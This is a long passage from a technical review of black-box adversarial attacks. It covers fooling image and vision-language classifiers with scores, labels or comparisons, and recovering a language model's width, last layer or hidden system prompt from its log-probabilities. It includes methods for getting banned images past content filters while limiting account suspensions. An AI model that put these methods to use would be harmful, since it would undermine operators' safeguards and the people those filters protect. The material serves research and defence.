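Published query counts often come from different models, budgets and images. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) reran 29 query-based attacks under the same conditions in *BlackboxBench*. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images, one per class, with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 and up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks. They raised the query limit to 100,000 for targeted attacks, because most attacks could not produce even one targeted example with 10,000.

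Early label-only attacks, including Boundary Attack, used many queries and still had low success rates. Those published after 2020 did better, and CISA did best. Almost all the score-based attacks eventually reached high untargeted success rates on ResNet-50, and differed mainly in how quickly they did so.

The success of score-based attacks depended heavily on the size of the permitted change. At 1/255, none succeeded on more than 31% of pictures. At 32/255, all of them reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. A detailed output is therefore of limited use when the permitted change is so small that there are few adversarial examples to find.

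Dashtbani and colleagues say attacks take dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels. This is a fair rough guide, but the two numbers measure different things. A score-based attack stops at its first success within a fixed query limit, while a label-only attack succeeds at the start and uses its queries to make the change as small as possible. Comparing the score-based Square Attack's 73 queries with the label-only Boundary Attack's 100,000 therefore exaggerates the value of scores.

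The number of queries needed also varies widely between pictures. Some pictures took thousands of queries, and on others every attack failed. Zheng and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries around these pictures and found them far from the pictures themselves. The attacks still ranked in the same order across five random sets of 1,000 pictures.

The best score-based attacks in the benchmark, such as MCG, also use a substitute model to find candidate directions, then use the target's scores to check or correct them. A substitute can be effective without any output from the target. In one CIFAR-10 setting on the BlackboxBench leaderboard, with ResNet-50 as the substitute, iterated FGSM fooled eight other networks 20% of the time on average, and the strongest transfer method fooled them 80% of the time. The two methods fooled the only adversarially trained network of the eight just 4% and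 5% of the time, respectively.

*TransferBench* (2025) instead tests attacks that start with several substitutes and add queries to refine them. Across 17 settings, the queries brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims. A substitute can still save a score-based attack many queries, even though a few queries may add little to an attack that already uses several substitutes.

### Logits and the saturated softmax

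In the logistic model, the slope of the score with respect to x₁ is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.43 at the starting point and about four billionths at (10.1, 0.2), where the logit is 20 and p rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Changing x₁ by 0.01 there has no visible effect on the score, but it still moves the logit by 0.02. Softmax outputs behave the same way when one logit is far above the rest, a condition called saturation.

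Saturation can also mislead attackers with full access to the model. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p_y − 1 for the correct class and pⱼ for every other class j. When the model is very confident in the correct class, all these values are close to zero, so an attack such as PGD has almost no gradient to follow.

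Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by writing their loss on the logits Z. Seshia and colleagues give the version that performed best for a target class t:

g(x) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ − Z_t, −κ )

The attack minimises the size of the change plus c · g, where c balances the two. In the earlier softmax example, "car" had a logit of 2.0 and "truck" 1.0. With "truck" as the target, g is 1.0, and it falls by one for every unit that "truck" gains on "car". If all the logits are multiplied by 20, every label stays the same, but the probability of "car" rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient practically disappears. The value of g rises to 20 and still falls by one for every unit gained. The constant κ sets how far the target must lead before the attack stops increasing that lead and works only on shrinking the change.

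With this loss, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a well-known defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant and then removes the division, which leaves the logits much larger than usual. The defence had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time, so most of the apparent robustness had come from a vanishing gradient.

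Gradient attacks can fail even when the loss hasn't saturated, for instance when its surface is so uneven that most searches stop in the wrong place. Researchers use the term gradient masking for any defence whose gradients are unhelpful to an attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on several models against which PGD was known to perform poorly. The first three in the table come from defences that train a network to keep its logits small (logit squeezing) or similar from one picture to another (clean logit pairing). The last is the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, attacked with L2 changes instead of the L-infinity changes it was trained on. The table shows each model's accuracy under attack.

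| Model | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST, L2 budget of 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |

"Many restarts" means 10,000 for the first two rows and 100 for the others. A developer who ran PGD once would have reported 70.6% for a model whose true figure is at most 2.6%. PGD used the model's parameters and Square Attack used only its scores, so better access did not guarantee a better attack. Someone with the parameters can also run Square Attack, and AutoAttack includes it for such cases. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, to avoid over-optimistic results.

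### Explanations as an attack signal

Some services return an explanation with each answer, such as a saliency map that marks the pixels that most influenced the answer. If the map is the gradient of the score, one query gives the attacker a gradient that would take 301,056 queries to estimate by finite differences.

An attack known as JSMA uses such derivatives directly. Seshia and colleagues give its formula for how useful it is to raise input i when the target class is t. Let a be the derivative of the target's probability with respect to that input, and b the sum of the derivatives for all other classes. Then

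S(i) = 0 if a < 0 or b > 0, and S(i) = a · |b| otherwise

The attack changes the inputs with the highest values first. The probabilities add up to 1, so any gain for the target is an equal loss for the other classes combined. This means b = −a, and the formula reduces to a² wherever a is positive. In the logistic example, with "negative" as the target, the derivatives are −0.43 for x₁ and 0.21 for x₂, which gives values of 0 and 0.046, so the attack would raise x₂. Lowering x₁ would work better, but this version of the formula ranks only increases.

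JSMA assumes white-box access, but anyone could run it against a service that returned the derivatives it uses. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of PGD and NES gives some idea of how much access to gradients helps. On the same images, PGD could succeed with the true gradient where NES failed or needed many more queries, because NES had to estimate the gradient from scores.

Many saliency maps show only how strongly each pixel influences the output, without showing whether an attacker should brighten or darken it. An attacker could still use such a map to limit a random search to the most influential pixels, which would leave fewer combinations to try.

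### When some queries cost more than others

For someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter, flagged queries matter more than others because each may count as an offence. A plain query count doesn't reflect this difference. Salmani and colleagues give the example of the social network X, which allows an account 2,400 posts a day but suspends it after roughly five to ten violations. The filter flags about half of the queries in an ordinary label-only attack, so with a limit of ten violations the attacker loses the account after about 20 posts.

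Earlier "stealthy" attacks minimised flagged queries alone, which creates a different problem. A stealthy version of HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries use up 10 accounts, while the unflagged ones use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account whenever the daily limit runs out. Salmani and colleagues therefore minimise the total:

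total cost = c* × (flagged queries) + (unflagged queries)

When c* is 100, each flagged query counts as 100 unflagged ones. An attack that makes 1,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, is then equivalent to 50,500 unflagged queries. An attack that makes 5,000 queries, 100 of them flagged, is equivalent to 14,900, less than a third as many.

They adapted two parts of existing attacks to this cost. Binary search now tests a point nearer the unflagged end instead of the midpoint, dividing the gap in the ratio 1 to c*. If c* is 9, the test point lies a tenth of the way from the unflagged end. At a c* of 1,000, ordinary binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this version. For the gradient estimate, the attacker moves the test points into the unflagged region and gives more weight to the few that are still flagged.

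With c* at 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, these changes reduced the median L2 distance that HopSkipJump achieved from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. With c* at 2 the gains were small, and one attack, GeoDA, did slightly worse on the first network (2.93 compared with 2.80).

Score-based attacks also have a smaller advantage under this measure than under raw query counts. Square Attack starts from the flagged picture and stops as soon as the label changes, so every query except the last is flagged. It takes 73 queries on average, so an attacker would commit 72 violations and lose seven accounts. The attacker may still prefer this to making thousands of label-only queries.

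Query averages also depend on which pictures they include. With an L2 budget of 5 on ResNet-50, Square Attack needed 616 queries on average and SimBA needed 582. These averages cover only successful attacks, and SimBA failed on 12.7% of pictures while Square Attack failed on 0.7%. On the pictures where Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack needed 287 queries on average and SimBA needed 563. Query counts also leave out computation on the attacker's own machine. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time as well, and found that some transfer attacks succeed notably more often when attacks are given equal time instead of an equal number of steps.

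### When labels are enough

An attacker often needs only labels when the search space is small, as in Hosseini and Poovendran's colour search and the grid search over rotations. If a fair share of the permitted changes fool the model, seeing the scores for failed attempts would save few queries.

Labels alone are also enough for an attacker with the time and means to make many queries, since decision-based attacks can eventually find small adversarial changes without scores. This limits what a service gains by falsifying its scores. Dashtbani and colleagues, who propose such a defence, note that it leaves the predicted label intact and so is not effective against decision-based attacks.

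An attacker can build a rough score from labels, as Ilyas and colleagues did, by querying the model with many noisy copies of a picture and counting how many get the desired label. With 50 copies per estimate, a 73-step search would take 3,650 queries. The method works only near the decision boundary, because further away all 50 copies get the same label.

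## Searching a semantic space with the model's scores

Estimating a gradient by finite differences takes six queries for a rotation with a shift, but 301,056 for all the pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour picture. A search over a few meaningful settings should therefore need few queries, and labels alone might sometimes be enough.

### Why fewer settings need fewer queries

Estimators such as NES, which use random directions, avoid this fixed cost, but their estimates still get worse as the space grows. If an attacker averages over m random directions in a space with n settings, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

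1 / √(1 + (n + 1)/m)

With 30 directions, the cosine is about 0.94 for three settings, so the estimate points in nearly the right direction. For 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is only about 0.014. The attacker can still make progress with this poor estimate, but needs many more steps.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove that when measurements are noisy, any method needs more queries in the worst case as the number of settings, n, grows. The error after T queries shrinks no faster than √(n/T), so doubling the number of settings doubles the queries needed to reach the same error. The proof covers bowl-shaped functions with a single minimum, but a network's loss does not have this shape, and many classifiers return scores without noise.

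Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) measured the saving in queries with *AutoZOOM*, an attack that searches a small set of numbers, which a decoder expands into a pixel change for the whole picture. Compared with the same attack on the full picture, it needed 35–40% fewer queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 95% fewer on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 search used only 6.25% of the original dimensions, so if the number of queries were proportional to dimension, it would have fallen by about 94%. The theory correctly predicts a saving, but it predicts the size poorly on small images.

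Label-only attacks also benefit from searching a smaller space. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) points out that a fixed number of random test directions covers a small space more evenly, so their errors cancel better. *Hard-label Manifolds* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries against robust models when the dimension is reduced.

But a smaller space may contain fewer successful attacks, a trade-off that *You Only Query Once* (2021) describes for coarse pixel changes. If no permitted brightness changes the label the model gives a picture, extra queries will not find an attack.

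### Searches with about ten queries

*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a search over very few settings. The main target was Jev, a model that answers questions about pictures with probabilities, ratings or boxes instead of free text. The attacker could add misleading text, add false evidence such as arrows, mark the wrong object, or rotate, tilt and mirror the picture. Each attack had four or five settings, such as text size or rotation angle. The search tried some combinations, kept the ones that brought Jev closest to a wrong answer, and varied them.

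Using Jev's scores, the search turned 50.75% of correct answers into wrong ones, with an average of 7.2 queries per image. Using only labels, which showed whether each attempt had succeeded, it reached 38.63% with 13.6 queries. Fixed settings with no search reached about 36%, so searching without scores gained little. Scores made a large difference at about ten queries per image, even in a space this small, but labels may be enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of queries and cover most of the combinations.

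Zeng and colleagues used a set of training images to choose one configuration for each type of attack, then applied it unchanged to other images. These attacks needed no queries on the new images and succeeded 33.15% of the time on average. The researchers excluded changes that altered the correct answer and audited a sample of the successes.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) searches over written instructions instead. A multimodal language model proposes edits to the background, the weather, or an object's material and colour, and an image editor carries them out. The classifier's margin shows which edit came closest to success. The language model then proposes variations on that edit, and the attack also combines edits. With at most 100 queries per picture, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of pictures, depending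 on the classifier.

Successful attacks took 6 to 14 queries on average. If failed attacks were included, and each used all 100 queries, the average on the most resistant classifier would rise from 14 to about 33.

Written instructions have no fixed number of settings, so the dimension argument does not directly explain these low counts. The language model probably helps by proposing large, plausible changes from the start. Song, Go and Jung did not run a label-only version, which would have shown how much the scores contributed. The model that proposed the edits also judged whether they preserved the main object, and no human checked the labels.

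### Score-based attacks inside a diffusion model

The latent of a diffusion model lies between these small spaces and the full set of pixels. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, moved six existing score-based attacks into the latent of Stable Diffusion 2.0:

1. **Invert.** The attacker runs the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards, as in IDATA.
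2. **Update.** A score-based attack tries small changes to the latent, decodes each result into a picture and sends it to the classifier. It looks for changes that raise the log-probability of the strongest wrong class. Each update may use at most 60 or 120 queries and may move no number in the latent by more than 0.1. It ends early if the label changes.
3. **Denoise.** The diffusion model removes some noise, with the original class name as its prompt.
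4. **Repeat.** The attacker updates the latent again after each of the five denoising steps. That makes six updates in total, with at most 360 or 720 queries.

For a 224 by 224 picture, this latent has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 numbers, 48 times fewer than the picture but slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image. By the formula above, 30 random directions give a cosine of about 0.1, which is seven times higher than in pixel space but far lower than with three settings. The individual numbers also have no clear meaning, unlike an angle or a brightness.

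Chen and colleagues attacked eleven ImageNet classifiers, whose average accuracy on the original pictures was 89.4%. The table gives their average accuracy under attack.

| Attack in the latent | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

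ZOsignSGD, the strongest attack, estimates the gradient from random directions and then moves every number in the latent by the same amount, up or down. SimBA changes one number at a time, so 120 queries can change less than 4% of the latent. Square Attack, which did very well on pixels, came fifth. Its squares suit filters applied directly to pixels, and the decoder probably reduces that advantage.

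The best transfer attack, APA-GC, reduced accuracy to 17.7%, compared with 12.1% for ZOsignSGD. Its images were also worse, with an FID of 72.0, compared with 59.6 for ZOsignSGD and 57.8 for the original images. On four adversarially trained models, APA-GC reduced accuracy to 16.5% and ZOsignSGD to 9.6%.

These figures are for attackers with different access, and the 17.7% is an average over many substitutes, some of them poorly matched. The experiment also has no pixel version of the six attacks with the same query budget, so it doesn't measure how many queries the smaller space saved.

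### Steering the denoising

In the basic attack, the denoising prompt is the correct class, so denoising works against the attacker. Chen and colleagues tried two ways to make denoising help the attacker instead.

In the simpler one, the attacker spends one extra query per step to find the classifier's runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. The diffusion model then combines three noise estimates:

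noise = ε(∅) + w · [ε(c) − ε(∅)] + s · [ε(r) − ε(∅)]

ε(c) is the estimate with the original class as the prompt, ε(r) uses the runner-up and ε(∅) uses a blank prompt. The weight w was 2.5, and s was 1.5 or 2.5. If the classifier's first choice is "taxi" and its second is "police car", the third term nudges the picture towards a police car. With s at 2.5 and up to 120 queries per update, ZOsignSGD left only 6.1% accuracy, but FID rose from 59.6 to 67.4.

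Alternatively, the attacker can search near the original prompt, using about 60 extra queries per step to find a small change to the prompt's embedding that helps the attack. This reduced ZOsignSGD's result at 60 queries per update from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised FID by only 0.7. Spending the extra queries on the latent instead worked better for ZOsignSGD (12.1%) but much worse for SimBA (70.8%, against 55.0% when searching the prompt).

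Steering towards the runner-up makes the correct label more likely to change. When s is 2.5, the runner-up has the same weight in the formula as the original class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance can introduce features of the competing class.

They report no human check of the labels. Their evidence that the pictures kept their meaning comes from FID and from measures that compare each altered picture with its original. On LPIPS, where lower is closer, ZOsignSGD with 720 queries scored 0.107 without guidance and 0.164 with the strongest runner-up guidance, while APA-GC scored 0.220. The unguided pictures stayed closer to the originals, but people would have to label them to establish how many still show the right object.

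### Scores against labels in the same latent

Chen and colleagues also ran a label-only attack, Latent-HSJA, on one classifier, ResNet-50, to compare levels of access. Latent-HSJA runs HopSkipJump on the latents of a GAN, and was introduced by Na, Ji and Kim (2022) in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Queries | Accuracy under attack | FID |
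|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 360 | 37.9% | 67.5 |
| Labels only | 720 | 39.4% | 66.0 |
| Labels only | 7,200 | 45.2% | 60.9 |
| Scores, updating at every step | 360 | 20.8% | 59.6 |
| Scores, updating at every step | 720 | 10.3% | 59.6 |
| Scores, updating only the first latent, limit 0.1 | 360 | 34.5% | 58.6 |
| Scores, updating only the first latent, limit 0.15 | 360 | 20.9% | 58.9 |

The label-only attack seems to get worse with more queries largely because saving a picture in 8-bit format rounds every colour value to one of 256 levels. The attack ends on the decision boundary, so this rounding returns many of the pictures to their original class. More queries bring the pictures closer to the originals, and more of them flip back. An attacker could avoid much of this by stopping a little further inside the wrong class, or by rounding each picture before querying it. The gap between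 10.3% and 39.4% therefore exaggerates the value of scores.

The attacks also differ in where they search. Latent-HSJA changes only the first, noisiest latent, while the main score-based attack updates the latent six times. In the last two rows of the table, the score-based attack also changes only the first latent. With the usual limit of 0.1 on how far the latent can move, it reduced accuracy to 34.5%, only slightly better than the 37.9% for Latent-HSJA, which uses labels. With a limit of 0.15, it reduced accuracy to 20.9%. Latent-HSJA had no such limit, so its accuracy is hard to compare with either figure.

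Image quality is better evidence that the scores helped. With 360 queries, every score-based version had an FID below 60, while the label-only attack needed 7,200 queries to reach 60.9. Across all eleven classifiers, the LPIPS at 720 queries was 0.184 with labels alone and 0.107 with scores. Both comparisons use the same label-only method, which dates from 2022 and was adapted from a different kind of generator. Newer label-only methods exist, such as *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

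### Models that answer in words

Many vision-language models return only text, though some services also return the log-probability of each word or word fragment. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker without log-probabilities can get a usable signal by questioning the model.

The experiment used 57 ImageNet pictures that every model had recognised correctly. An attack succeeded if the model answered no to a question such as "Does this image contain a dog?" The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 and make up to 1,000 queries. Because the attack searches over pixels rather than a semantic space, it tests only the value of the model's output.

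Asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 100 failed. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to show a small improvement. Asking the model to compare two pictures worked better. The attacker uses Square Attack to alter the current picture slightly, shows the model both versions, and asks which is less likely to contain a dog. If the model chooses the altered picture, the attacker keeps it.

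Zhang and colleagues checked the Qwen model's choices against its actual logits. It wrongly chose the new picture only when the two pictures had nearly equal logits. Its more common error was rejecting a real improvement, which wastes a query but does no other harm.

The table gives success rates for the six models that return log-probabilities. The transfer attack uses three public image models as substitutes.

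| Model | Log-probabilities | Comparisons | Transfer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 93.0% | 5.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 96.5% | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 82.5% | 47.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 45.6% | 26.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 10.5% | 28.1% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.7% | 50.8% | 92.9% |

Log-probabilities were much more useful than comparisons for five of the six models. The large Llama model is the exception, though the difference is only ten of 57 pictures. Its log-probabilities still had some use, since an attack that started from the transfer result and then used them succeeded 80.7% of the time.

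Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, since the smallest model always chose the first picture regardless of order and so gave the attacker no information. With log-probabilities, however, the largest Qwen and Llama models were the hardest to fool in their families. Greater size seems to have made the comparisons more informative without making the models easier to fool. The Claude models also don't follow the pattern. Attacks using comparisons succeeded on 45.6% of pictures with Haiku 3.5 and 26.3% with the larger Opus 4.

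In theory, a search can do nearly as well with comparisons as with numerical scores. Jamieson and colleagues prove that, as queries accumulate, a search using comparisons can improve at the same rate as one using noisy measurements. The comparisons must be right more often than wrong, and the smallest Qwen model's were not. Log-probabilities are also far more precise than the noisy measurements in the proof, so the proof is consistent with their advantage over comparisons in the experiment.

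For models that return only text, comparisons worked best when added to transfer. Alone, they did worse than transfer on nine of the ten models tested. On Claude Opus 4, transfer succeeded on 31.6% of pictures and comparisons on 26.3%, but refining the transfer result with comparisons succeeded on 64.9%.

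## What output probabilities reveal about the model itself

Scores can reveal a model's parameters, its size or text that its operator has hidden from users. They can also help an attacker craft adversarial inputs. Copying the parameters makes this easier, because the attacker then has white-box access and can test any number of inputs without querying the original model again.

### Solving for the parameters

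A logistic model with n inputs has n weights and a bias:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The left side is the log-odds, which anyone who receives the probability p can calculate. Each query gives one linear equation, so n + 1 suitable queries determine all n + 1 unknowns. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this simple method worked on models hosted by commercial prediction services.

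With two inputs, three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −1 |

The three points must not lie on one line. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), for example, would give no information about x₂.

An attacker who sees only labels has to find the decision boundary, the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, which is determined by two points. One lies between (−1, 0) and (0, 0), and the other between (0, 0) and (0, 1). Checking the three endpoints takes 3 queries, and locating each boundary point to within 0.001 by repeated halving takes 10 more, for a total of 23. The attacker then knows only the ratios of the parameters, because a model with weights 4 and −2 and a bias of 1 gives the same labels as the original at every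 point. Its probability at (0, 0), however, is 0.73 instead of 0.62.

The gap between scores and labels was larger in practice. On a range of two-class datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to copy a model that returned scores and about 2,050 for one that returned only labels. Another label-only method, which repeatedly retrained a copy and queried points near its decision boundary, matched the original on over 99% of inputs after 827 queries. For small neural networks, 5,410 queries with scores gave over 99.9% agreement, while 108,200 with labels gave about 99.2%. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places did not weaken the equation-solving attack.

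A copied model can also expose the original model's training data. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the image that the model scored highest for each person. Attacking all 40 people in the training set this way would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces on their own computer.

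### Finding a language model's width

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment. For each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The last layer computes these logits from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state g:

z = W · g

W has one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden state. The length of the hidden state is the model's width, usually a few thousand. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of W's columns, so the lists span at most as many dimensions as the model's width.

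A model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two might have logits (g₁, g₂, g₁ + g₂, g₁ − g₂). Two prompts might produce (2, 1, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), and a third (4, 3, 7, 1), which is twice the first plus the second. Every other output will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the width is two.

Computers round numbers, so real outputs never fit such combinations exactly. The attacker instead measures how much the outputs vary in each independent direction and looks for a sharp drop in that variation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates within one of the true width for five of six public models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

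Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let users add a number, the logit bias, to any token's logit. An attacker could use this to bring any token into the top five. Suppose that, with a bias of 20, a rare token has a log-probability of −0.01 and the usual top token has −5.01. The rare token's logit is 5 higher, so without the bias it would be 15 lower. Each query reveals the logits of four tokens relative to that of the usual top token.

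Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

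OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. For ada and babbage, the attack also recovered W, although only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. W is a small part of a language model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. Their measurements for gpt-3.5-turbo showed a drop between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed the true width was 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would raise the measured number. From this they inferred that the model used around 7 billion parameters at a time, which is less certain than the width estimate because it assumes the model has the usual proportions.

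OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, making the attack harder or more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities isn't enough to prevent it. If users can still set a logit bias, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's logit. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service returned the top five log-probabilities. Removing logit bias would block every method that Finlayson and colleagues knew of, but developers also use it, for example, to stop a model from using certain words.

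### Recovering a hidden prompt

Companies often put hidden instructions, called a system message, before the user's text. These instructions affect the probability of every token that follows, so the probabilities contain clues to what the instructions are.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a second model to turn these clues back into text:

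1. **Collect.** At each step of the reply, the attacker obtains log-probabilities for slightly more tokens than the model's width.
2. **Compress.** The attacker subtracts one token's log-probability from the others. The differences are differences between logits, so they hold the same information as the hidden state. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this takes about 4,600 values per step instead of 100,277.
3. **Translate.** The second model reads the compressed values from up to 64 steps and writes its guess at the prompt. It has learned to do this from 2 million known prompts and the target model's responses to them.

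Using many steps helps because some parts of a prompt affect the reply only later in the text. The table shows how often three methods recovered the exact prompts given to Llama 2 Chat.

| Hidden prompts | From the reply's text alone | Best earlier method using log-probabilities | New method, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 21.1% | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 8.2% | 60.5% |
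| Conversations with an assistant | 1.2% | 6.6% | 13.0% |

System messages were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, the guesses scored 38% and 34% for overlap with the true tokens, compared with 89% for ordinary prompts similar to the training set. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower for system messages because developers train models not to reveal them.

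Asking a model to repeat its prompt sometimes worked better than using its probabilities. The original Llama 2, without chat training, tends to repeat its input, and the best of several such requests recovered 61.5% of code prompts, compared with 48.1% for the new method. The trained translator also adapted poorly to other models, and did worse than the text-only method when applied to Mistral 7B.

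Log-probabilities can also reveal details of a picture. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models one-word questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from the logits. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that affected the answer, such as blur or noise. A longer list of top logits also revealed the sphere's size and material and, less reliably, facts about other objects. This is a risk when a service shows the scores to someone who is not supposed to see the picture, rather than to the person who sent it.

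### What the top K values leave open

If a service returns values for only the K most likely tokens and offers no logit bias, the attacker has to guess the other tokens' values. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much remains unknown after one such reply.

Suppose first that the service returns raw logits. Each hidden logit can be anything up to τ, the lowest one shown. The hidden tokens' total probability is largest when all their logits equal τ, which gives

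U_K = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Z is the sum of e^z over the logits shown. U_K is also the greatest possible distance between two distributions that fit the reply, measured by how much probability one would have to move to turn the first into the second.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100 tokens and shows only its top two logits, 5 and 1. The exponentials of these logits add up to Z, which is about 151. Each of the 98 hidden tokens can add at most e^1, or about 2.72, so together they can add at most about 266. U_K is then 266/(151 + 266), or about 64%, so the hidden tokens could have anywhere from 0% to 64% of the probability.

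Log-probabilities leave the attacker with much less uncertainty because they are scaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If the same two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.016, the other 98 must share about 8%. The attacker doesn't know how they share it, but the uncertainty has fallen from 64% to 8%. On a small Qwen3 model with K at 20, Nie and colleagues found an average uncertainty of 90.8% for raw logits and 17.6% for log-probabilities. A service that returns log-probabilities therefore reveals more than one that returns the same number of raw logits.

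These limits apply to one reply at one position in the text. An attacker may learn more by combining replies, because a model's limited width creates relationships among its outputs.

### What services return

Policies on sharing output probabilities differ between models and have changed over time. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a limit of five alternatives per token. The limit later rose, and a user posted a working request for the top 20 from GPT-4.1 nano in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Fedzechkina and colleagues also report that many leading models' interfaces expose the top 20.

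Providers have restricted access to log-probabilities more tightly for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In 2025 Microsoft listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for the reasoning models it hosts. According to its documentation, OpenAI allows log-probabilities for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only when the developer sets the reasoning effort to "none". Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported error messages from other models in the GPT-5 series, though one user still received some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. The rules for GPT-6 models may differ.

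Access to log-probabilities can also depend on which interface a developer uses. A developer who requested them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's received an error, and someone replying on Google's forum confirmed that this interface did not support them. The Claude models that Zhang and colleagues attacked with picture comparisons returned only text.

### Reasoning text as a detailed output

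A competitor can train a model to imitate the written reasoning that shows how another model reached its answers. Nie and colleagues compared this with training on logits. Their "teacher" was a small Qwen3 model. Extra mathematics training had raised its score on a set of school-level problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. The "student" began as the same model without that training, and they measured how much of the 40.6-point gain the student recovered.

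| What the student learned from | Student's score | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 log-probabilities | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| All logits | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 answers with written reasoning | 43.0% | 96.1% |

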